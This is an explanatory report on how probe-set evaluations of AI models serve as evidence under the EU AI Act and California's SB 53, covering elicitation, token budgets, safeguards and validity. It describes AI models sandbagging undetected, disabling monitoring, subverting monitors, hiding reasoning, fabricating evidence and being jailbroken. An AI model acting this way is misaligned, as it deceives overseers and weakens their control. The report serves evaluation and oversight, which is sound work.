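# Probe-set evaluations as evidence of AI capability for regulators

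## Probe sets, evaluation records and what the law asks them to show

In a probe-set evaluation, the tester writes a list of inputs in advance, gives each one to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, scores every response by a fixed rule and keeps the results. Most of the benchmarks that AI companies use to compare their language models work this way, as do many of their pre-release safety tests. For years the results mainly interested researchers and customers. Then the European Union and California required the developers of the largest models to report on how they assess severe risks, and officials who took no part in the testing began to receive the results. Those officials have to decide what they can conclude from a clean set of scores about a product that millions of people use.

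A *probe* is one test input or task, together with a rule for scoring the model's response. (Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use "probe" differently, for a tool that reads a model's internal states.) A *probe set* is a list of probes that the tester fixes before the test and runs on every model in the same way. The *scorer* applies the rule, and may be a few lines of code that check for the right answer, a second AI model, or a person. The *evaluation record* consists of the model's identifier, the date, the settings, the responses and the scores.

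If two models answer the same fixed list of, say, 500 questions, anyone can compare their results, and a sceptic can run the list again. The drawbacks are that the list is finite and that anyone who has seen it knows which questions are on it.

### One run, from input to stored score

In a probe about breaking into computers, for example, the input to a chatbot might be a request for instructions to get into a neighbour's home router. The scoring rule counts the response as a failure if it contains steps that would work.

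The tester first chooses the exact model. Companies often serve several versions under one product name, so the record needs the version's own identifier. The tester then sets the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input), the tools the model may use, the maximum length of its answer, and the temperature, a number that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. A program sends the input. The model generates its response piece by piece, picking each piece at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability, so the same input may get a different response the next time. The chance that a given input produces the behaviour of interest on a single try is that input's *elicitation probability*. If a certain wording elicits break-in instructions one time in fifty, a tester who tries it once will very probably record a pass.

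Next the scorer reads the response. The rule in this example requires judgement because the chatbot may refuse, lecture on router security, or give two real steps and a useless third, and the scorer has to decide which responses count as help. The program then saves the score to a file with the response and moves on to the next probe. At the end someone adds up the scores. Outsiders often see only the total, such as "no failures in 1,000", and cannot determine from it what standards the scorer used or whether the public product's filters were on.

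### A library of twenty probes

The Cloud Security Alliance's *From Declaration to Detection* (2026) presents a probe library small enough to examine in full. The Alliance, an industry body for cloud-computing security, had earlier proposed a card on which AI developers report the values they built into their systems, the biases they know of and the people they consulted. The library is meant to check these self-reports against the systems' behaviour.

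The probe set has 20 probes across the card's six fields. Each entry contains the prompt, the part of the card it relates to, and a note on how a revealing answer differs from an evasive one. Direct probes are plain questions. Indirect probes embed the question in an everyday task, such as replying to a customer, and the rater looks for the value the model puts first. Stress probes add pressure, for instance by forcing a yes or no answer to an ethically loaded question. Closure probes check whether the model stops after answering. Boundary probes ask the model for information about itself that it cannot have.

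For every run, the tester stores the raw response with its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the text. Changing even one comma changes the hash, so anyone who has the original hash can check whether somebody has edited the response since. The tester stores the score in a separate layer. A human rater, never the system under test, gives each response one of five labels (explicit, implicit, evasion, contradiction or null).

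The first comparison was between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The two models got the same label on three of the nine probes for which the Cloud Security Alliance published side-by-side ratings. They differed sharply when asked for evidence that low-income communities, indigenous groups or the Global South had had a say in the model's values. Gemini answered with three confident paragraphs of named initiatives, although it had no access to records that could confirm any of them. Claude answered in its first sentence that it could not show such evidence.

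This is thin evidence for any general claim. The headline finding is that boundary probes separate models best, five times out of five, but the published table classes two of those five as direct and indirect probes, which leaves three. The hash shows that a response is unaltered, but not that the rater scored it correctly. The rater marked one response as a fabrication, believing that the version of Gemini it named did not exist. If the rater had been mistaken, the record would still have passed every integrity check with the wrong score in it. A hash also doesn't help with runs that a tester decides not to store.

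### Four claims, four kinds of probe

Companies offer evaluation records as evidence of four different things, and the tester has to set up the run differently for each.

*Capability* is what a model can do when somebody helps it perform at its best. A capability probe might give the model a program with a known security hole, a command line and eight hours, and count any working attack as a success. Because the tester wants to find the most the model can do, it makes sense to use a version without refusal training, try many prompts and allow repeated attempts. Testers call this work *elicitation*.

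*Propensity* is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation. Suppose a tester sets up a server that is slowed by its monitoring software, then asks the model to speed it up. The model fails if it switches the monitoring off without asking. Coaching would ruin this probe, because the tester wants to know what the model does without hints. In the Cloud Security Alliance run, Gemini showed a propensity to offer further help. It ended eight of nine answers by offering to do more, even after completing a tightly specified task.

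*Ordinary performance* is how well the model does everyday tasks for typical users. A probe might contain a rental contract and the question of when the tenant has to give notice, with the answer scored on whether the date is right. Evaluators should use the same wording and settings as customers. An average is a sensible summary here, but it can be badly misleading for a dangerous capability, since one success in twenty may be all an attacker needs.

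The fourth claim is about the strength of *safeguards*, which are measures, such as refusal training or a filter, meant to stop users getting harmful help from a capable model. In a safeguard probe, for example, the user claims to teach a security course and asks for working attack code. The model fails if the user gets the code. For this claim, the tester has to use the product exactly as customers get it, including any filters.

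A capability probe and a safeguard probe can use identical wording. If a tester requests attack code from a version of the model without refusals and gets none, that is some evidence that the model cannot write it. The same result from the finished product could also come from a model that can write such code very well but refuses to. Only the entry for the model version and settings distinguishes these cases, so a record without it is of little use to a regulator.

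### Article 55 and the start of enforcement

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones on the market. The European Commission presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review.

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The first duty requires testing, but a provider must still judge the risks to meet the second, however many tests it has run. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source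 models are not exempt from these extra obligations.

The article does not specify which tests to run, how many, or what result would be good enough. Much of the detail is in a code of practice from July 2025, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) covers systemic risk. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance by other suitable means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

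The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out the timetable. Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order corrective measures. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

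The Commission sent information requests within the month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which is hard to reconcile with Borak's earlier report. It adds that one group of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. If written answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can request any level of access, from an ordinary software connection up to the model's weights and source code. It can also require the provider to switch off logging where necessary to protect the evaluation's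 integrity and confidentiality, which prevents the provider from obtaining the Commission's probes.

### Where the Code calls for a test

Signatories of the Code must identify their model's systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Under Measure 3.2 of the European Commission's chapter, they must run model evaluations for each risk that are at least state of the art. The listed methods include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (people trying to make the model misbehave) and trials of how much a model helps a human. A fixed probe set cannot meet this duty by itself, because the evaluations must also include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour.

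The first quality rule in Appendix 3 is rigour, which has three parts. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting. A provider can show it through large enough samples, test questions kept out of the training data, repeated runs under varied conditions and close reading of the transcripts. Reproducibility means that others get consistent results from the same data and code. External validity means that the results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment", which is the inference a regulator wants to draw. The suggested evidence for it is documentation of the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. It seems a provider could largely satisfy this requirement by describing the gap between test and use, and the chapter gives no method for measuring that gap.

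When eliciting a model's capabilities, signatories must minimise the risk that a test understates what the model can do, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Their elicitation must match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the scenario being tested. A test for misuse by a curious teenager therefore needs less work than one for misuse by a well-equipped criminal group, and a provider can make its test easier by choosing scenarios with less capable attackers.

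A separate rule requires a provider to test a safeguard more broadly and deeply the more its case depends on that safeguard. The tests must include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and fine-tuning attacks (further training that removes them). The provider must also take into account whether anyone has already circumvented the safeguard and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

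Under the European Commission's chapter, evaluators should have relevant expertise, and three years' work in the field is one indication of this. At least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most risks with most methods. Evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards where the test needs it, and engineering help to find refusals that artificially lower capability scores. Besides running its own tests, a provider must bring in independent external evaluators unless its model is no riskier than an earlier, safe one, or it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission has asked outside experts to help develop requirements for what "qualified" and "independent" should mean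 in practice.

The provider reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply the results and explain how it ran the test, elicited the model's capabilities and scored the responses. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, or more if the AI Office asks. Five samples can easily miss scoring errors. If a scorer wrongly passed 50 of 1,000 responses, an official who read only five random samples would have about a 23 percent chance of seeing even one of those 50.

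Between full assessments, signatories carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, which need not meet the standards in Appendix 3. A regulator who reads a score should ask whether it came from a full assessment or a lighter-touch evaluation.

### Where it calls for a judgement

Other provisions of the same chapter require signatories to reach a conclusion about risk. Under Measure 3.4 they estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and the estimate may be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". Measure 4.1 requires them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 allows them to go ahead only if it is. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of probes for any of these measures.

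Providers use risk tiers to get from test results to a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, the provider must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached. For example, a provider might define a tier as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, run capability probes, and place its model below that tier. The probes measure the model's capability, but the provider must still decide whether the risk is acceptable, justify that decision in the Model Report, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also leave a safety margin that accounts for factors including weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and users who get round the safeguards. The European Commission does not fix the size of the margin.

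One provision, in Appendix 2, does rely largely on scores. A provider needs no external evaluators for a risk if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about, and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. Lightweight benchmarks are usually probe sets, so a few hundred stored scores can help determine whether anyone outside the provider examines the model for that risk.

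A newer EU rule comes closer than any of these to a legal standard for safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It covers systems intended to generate such material, as well as any system where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to recital 12, adequate safeguards are in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output, even when users try to get round them without significant technical modification. A test can establish whether an outcome is reproducible,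 but someone again has to judge whether the provider has reduced its likelihood "sufficiently".

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require developers to run any particular test. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework describing how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations and use third parties to assess risk. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

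Applying the bill's central term, "catastrophic risk", requires judgement. It means a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, but developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage such risks. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software, by contrast, requires a particular kind of audit.

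Under Californian law, an evaluation record therefore matters mainly as support for a developer's statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. A company that in good faith calls its model low-risk because a probe set found no problems is exempt if that was a reasonable reading of the record, so what a clean record supports is partly a legal question. An incident is also reportable if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

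*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the logic: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This checking depends on officials who can tell a strong record from a weak one.

### A thousand probes and ten million requests

Suppose a regulator finds an evaluation record in a provider's report on a new chatbot. The probe set contained 1,000 requests for working attack code, a kind of help the provider forbids. Any response that supplied the code counted as a failure, and the scorer found none. The provider offers the record as evidence that people cannot get attack code from the chatbot.

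Once on the market, the chatbot receives 10 million relevant requests a day. A request is relevant if it falls in the area the probes cover, whoever sends it. Most come from students and security engineers, and a few come from people who intend harm. Ten million a day is about 116 a second, so the chatbot receives as many in nine seconds as the tester sent in the whole evaluation.

To get from this record to the provider's claim, the regulator has to accept several premises:

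1. The scores are right, and a pass shows what the provider takes it to show.
2. The probes measure the thing that the legal rule is about.
3. A thousand probes are enough to rule out failures that would matter at 10 million requests a day.
4. People who want the attack code will not find inputs that work better than those on the list.
5. The model behaves in use as it behaved in the test.
6. The model now in service is still the one that the tester examined.

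The provider could have handed over the same record, with the same 1,000 passes, if any one of these were false.

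## What success and failure on a probe each prove

If one of the thousand requests had produced working attack code, the regulator would have known that the model can write attack code, at least under the conditions of the test, whatever the other 999 responses contained. The provider's clean record is much weaker evidence that the model cannot. Each response shows only that one request, sent once with one group of settings, did not produce working attack code. The model may be unable to write it, but it may also have refused, misread the request or run out of room for its answer.

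If a model responds to a probe with attack code, the provider scores the response as a failure of its safeguards. As evidence about capability, the same response is a success because the model did the task, and a refusal is a failure. One valid success proves that the model has the capability under the test conditions, but a failure proves only that this attempt did not bring it out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this reasoning to biology. It reports four tests of skills that a novice would need help with to create a known biological threat. Astra scored above OpenAI's threshold on three and below it on one, and OpenAI treats the model as having the capability as a precaution.

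### Successes that mislead

A success has to be valid, though. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known security holes in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each hole into a working attack. Astra got full marks, but on one task it could not exploit the hole described, so it recalled a different one that was already public and used that instead. This is good evidence that Astra can attack a vulnerable copy of V8, but weaker evidence that it can work out an attack from a bug report and a patch. OpenAI suspected that old security holes in the training data had inflated the score, so it built a second set from 20 holes that became public after that data ended (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two holes that nobody had reported.

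Testers can also give the answer away by accident. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that exactly one would, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI is retiring the test.

Even a valid success depends on the help the tester gave. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five hard benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was right. A hacker gets that feedback from the attack itself, which either works or doesn't, but someone who asks for expert advice usually has no such check. The researchers also gave credit if any submission in a run was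 correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. For a user who can't recognise the right answer, a correct answer among wrong ones may be worth little.

### Which claims need which premises

The provider's first premise was that a pass shows its claim about the model to be true. The support this premise needs depends on the claim. If the provider claims that its model *cannot* write attack code, the tester must have brought out the model's best performance.

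| Premise | The model can do it | The model cannot do it | The model tends not to do it | The model does everyday tasks well | Safeguards stop users getting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tester brought the model to its best performance | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 2. The probes call on the capability or behaviour that the rule names | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. There were enough probes for the result to mean something | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
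| 4. The tester pressed as hard as a determined misuser would | no | follows from 1 | no | no | yes |
| 5. The model behaves in tests as it does in use | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. The provider deploys the model that the tester examined, and it stays the same | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Showing that a model can do something takes the least evidence. One valid success is enough if the task requires the capability named in the rule and the provider releases the same model that was tested. The success counts even if the model recognised the test, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. However, a model may be able to hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform on purpose without being detected when testers push it to.

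A claim that a model is unable to do something depends on almost every premise in the table. The exception is the fourth, which follows automatically if the tester drew out the model's best performance, since nobody can get more from a model than that. If the tester didn't, the fourth premise no longer holds either, and an attacker who works harder may succeed where the tester failed.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state such assumptions openly and defend them. The assumptions it lists include that elicitation was adequate, that the test tasks are valid stand-ins for the real ones, and that the account of how harm could occur is complete. It concedes that developers cannot yet justify many of these well, and argues that development should stop where they can't. Neither the EU nor California has adopted this severe rule, but a regulator can ask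 for the list of assumptions without adopting it.

### Five ways to get more out of a model

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about "a testing configuration". Testers can change that configuration in several ways, and the resulting gains vary a lot from task to task.

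Better prompting is the easiest way to improve a model's performance. The tester can rewrite unclear instructions, or tell the model to plan and to split the task into steps. Tools help with work that a model cannot do by writing text alone. To break into a server, for example, a model needs a command line and a *scaffold*, which is software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and lets it continue.

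Repeated attempts help because the model's output varies. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model revise its answer raised the average score by 17 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and by 6 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. They also divided the same total amount of computing among ten fresh attempts. The chance that at least one attempt passed a fixed threshold rose from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, but only from 67 to 70 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks.

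The computing budget limits how long the model can work. Testers usually count it in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on FrontierMath from 1 million tokens to 10 million, the average score rose by about 12 points, a rough figure because there were only 12 problems. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. A tester who varied only the budget would have concluded that the models had reached their limit on HealthBench, but ten fresh starts would have taken them well beyond it.

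Further training is the most invasive method. A tester may train the model on similar tasks or use a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained to answer requests that the public product would refuse. Refusals made a large difference on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63.33 percent, or 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct. These scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasions and 6 wrong answers. If the 16 are left out, Astra got 38 of 44 right, or 86 percent. Astra is therefore below the threshold if refusals count as wrong answers, and above it if they count as correct or are left out.

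Removing refusals doesn't always raise the score. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the public version of Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reports the higher figure, which is sensible when the goal is to measure the model's best performance.

### The same model at two budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much results can depend on a single setting, the number of tokens a model may use on each task. It uses the *80 percent time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds four times in five. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes on a suite of hacking challenges when it could use 2.5 million tokens on each, and about four hours when it could use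 50 million. For the most advanced models, AISI estimates that the same increase raises the horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

If a rule treated a horizon of eight hours as dangerous, those models would be far below the threshold at the smaller budget and far above it at the larger one. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026, so the estimate seems to extend beyond anything the models had attempted. But a separate exercise also suggests that performance depends on the token budget. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

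Small token budgets understate a model's ability on long tasks in particular. Models need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. A failure may then mean only that the model ran out of tokens. This matters for regulation because the attacks that officials worry about most tend to be long.

The larger budget isn't expensive, either. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the company Irregular, put the average cost of a run at the 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the maximum at under $60. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The total cost is higher for an evaluator, who pays for hundreds of runs, than for an attacker, who may need only one.

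All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the hacking challenges were still improving noticeably at 50 million tokens. AISI therefore wants evaluators to report a curve of scores against token budgets, and to treat the result as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test ends. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only for the scaffold and methods the tester used.

### What testers write down

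Elicitation depends partly on the tester's skill, so a regulator needs to know what the tester tried. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* aims to make the work more systematic. Researchers first choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot study. They then fix gross errors, check that the model is using its tools properly and try prompting techniques that might help. They report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts and outsiders can see how thoroughly they searched. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

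AISI, like the EU's Code of Practice, relates the effort to the people who might misuse the model. Evidence that a lone amateur would fail therefore does not show that a group able to build a scaffold and pay for many attempts would also fail.

Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning their prompts to fit one particular list of probes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, addresses this in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that testers explore with a handful of probes, tune their methods on 70 to 80 percent of the list, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent out of sight until the final scoring. With 200 probes, that might leave only 50 for the result that the regulator sees. The guidance also asks testers to record the settings they discarded and why, the reasoning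 budget, the company that served the model, and whether safeguards were on.

Developers' public reports have often given much less detail than this. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers reported about elicitation with what the Code requires. Three described some methods. Anthropic reported flexible token limits, tools and helpful-only versions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts at each cybersecurity task for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI mentioned helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting in its report on GPT-5, but did not specify which tests used them. For the other five, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry was "Not Mentioned".

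That entry doesn't prove that those five companies made no effort, and the comparison predates the Commission's enforcement powers. But anyone who read a low capability score from one of them at the time couldn't tell whether the model lacked the capability or the testers hadn't tried hard enough to find it.

The more open developers don't claim to have found the limit either. OpenAI calls its Astra evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities". In 2024, AISI admitted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it was a long way from drawing out the capabilities that a well-motivated actor could. Its methods have improved since, but the budget results show how much a standard test could still miss in 2026. A provider can therefore make the first premise more plausible by documenting a serious search, but can rarely establish it.

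### Safe because unable

For several years, much depended on that premise. A *safety case* is a structured argument that an AI system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two ideas that safety cases often rely on. The first is that a model which doesn't show a capability in evaluations probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see weaker precursor abilities before the dangerous ones arrive.

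Companies could use this *inability argument* without proving anything about their filters. If a model fails a basic biology quiz, it will be of little help in building a biological weapon, however the user words the request. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that the argument was becoming harder to make because models were reaching top scores on the tests. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

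He was nearly right about cybersecurity. In February 2026, 13 months after the article, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" capability in that field. The top level, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model had the capability. By 1 September it had that proof, including an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

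Anthropic had reached a similar point in June, when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards to block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. The company would have had little reason to split the release if it had thought the model couldn't do the blocked work.

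Developers still use the inability argument for higher thresholds and in other fields. OpenAI uses it to classify Astra as below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic used it in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, which it judged not close to replacing its own research staff. Anthropic used the argument again before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, when it concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes how much that conclusion depends on labor-intensive evaluations.

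OpenAI reached such a conclusion about biology from four tests that stand in for the design skills an expert would need to create a new threat. Astra fell below the threshold on all four. On one, predicting how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The previous model had scored 0.529, so there was no sign of progress. OpenAI says thresholds for the other three are hard to set, and it based its preliminary ones partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The results are some evidence of a real limit, especially as OpenAI also tried helpful-only versions on those three. But the conclusion holds only if Astra would still fall short with better elicitation and the thresholds are roughly right.

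OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematics problems to solve while it wrote code, and a monitor noticed every time. The company concluded that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, calls that conclusion unjustified. The critic has a point, because Astra's failures rule out only the methods it tried, and others might work.

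So Shlegeris overgeneralized if he meant every kind of danger, but the fields where the argument has failed include one where attacks are already common. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of an Anthropic system card, Anthropic's policy has since February 2026 put less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

### When the safeguards have to carry the case

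Once a model can do something dangerous, a provider that wants to release it has to show that people won't be able to use that capability. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the publication Transformer that the claim is then that the AI can't do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard".

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch these, so the release depends on how well all the safeguards work together.

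If the provider claims that the chatbot can't write attack code, the regulator should check the chatbot's record for how hard the tester tried to help it succeed. If the provider claims that safeguards hold, the regulator should check how hard the tester tried to defeat them. A thousand plain requests for attack code are poor evidence for either claim, because they give the model no tools or second attempts and don't include the tricks that a determined misuser would use.

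### How long a finding of inability lasts

Defenders of the inability argument can reply that a test doesn't have to find the model's best performance, as long as the model falls so far below the danger level that no plausible improvement in elicitation would bring it up to that level. A safety margin is meant to allow for such improvements, and the reply is a good one when the margin is wide. For example, a better prompt won't enable a model that can't write a working program to take over a power grid.

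AISI's figures give some idea of how wide the margin has to be. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million multiplied the time horizon by six for one model and by about seven at the frontier. A provider that tested at the smaller budget would have needed at least that much margin to allow for this setting alone. AISI had earlier estimated, also at 2.5 million tokens, that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold difference is about 13 months of progress. Better scaffolds or further training could require an even wider margin.

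The provider also needs a test hard enough that the model still fails some of its tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's hacking suite even with 2.5 million tokens. Scores like these are strong evidence of capability, but they cannot show how much harder a task would have to be before the models failed. A provider therefore could not use that suite to argue that such a model is safely below a higher threshold.

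Even a wide margin shrinks after release. The model may stay the same while tokens get cheaper, other people write better scaffolds, and the provider adds new tools or lets customers train the model further. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* recommends that developers forecast such improvements, watch for them and repeat the evaluations as conditions change. A provider could attach an expiry date to its finding and name the events that would end it sooner, such as the launch of a fine-tuning service. When the margin gets too small, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it, but a company that has published the weights can repeat the tests without being able to recall the copies.

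## Whether the probes measure the capability named in the rule

A tester who works hard to bring out a model's best performance can still learn little about a danger if the tasks have little to do with it. The thousand probes in the provider's record are requests for attack code, but the EU's Code of Practice covers large-scale cyberattacks, and writing code is only part of carrying one out. The provider has to show that the probes measure the capability named in the rule before the regulator can rely on the score.

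*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where nobody can measure personality directly to check the results of a personality test. AI testers likewise cannot measure "reasoning" or "safety" directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

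Validity is easy to confuse with reliability and coverage. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and its coverage is the share of the relevant material it tests. The written part of a driving test can be reliable and cover every sign in the rulebook, but a good mark on it doesn't show that the candidate can drive.

The Code's quality rules don't name construct validity. Their requirement of external validity comes close, but a provider could show that a model answers biology questions equally well in the laboratory and in the finished product without showing that those questions have anything to do with weapons.

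### A biology quiz as evidence about weapons

Suppose a provider reports that its model scored 60 percent on a multiple-choice biology test, below the provider's own threshold of 80 percent, and offers this as evidence that the model would be little help to someone who wanted to make a biological weapon. The test is cheap, a few lines of code can score it, and biologists agree on the answers.

However, the rule is about helping a person, and no person takes part in the test. Someone with a real project has to plan it, do practical work and notice when something has gone wrong, often without knowing what to ask. The test supplies a well-formed question and lists the right answer among the options, so a model can gain marks by guessing. With four options, a model that knows 73 percent of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score about 80 percent on average. Bean and colleagues add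 that multiple-choice tests can be gamed and rarely resemble real use.

The score can therefore overstate or understate the capability. A model may pick the right option by elimination when it could not have produced the answer without seeing the options. Another model may do badly on textbook detail but still be good at finding out why a beginner's experiment failed. The low score supports the provider's claim only if the questions test knowledge that any useful helper would need. That may well be true of very basic questions, but the provider has to argue for it.

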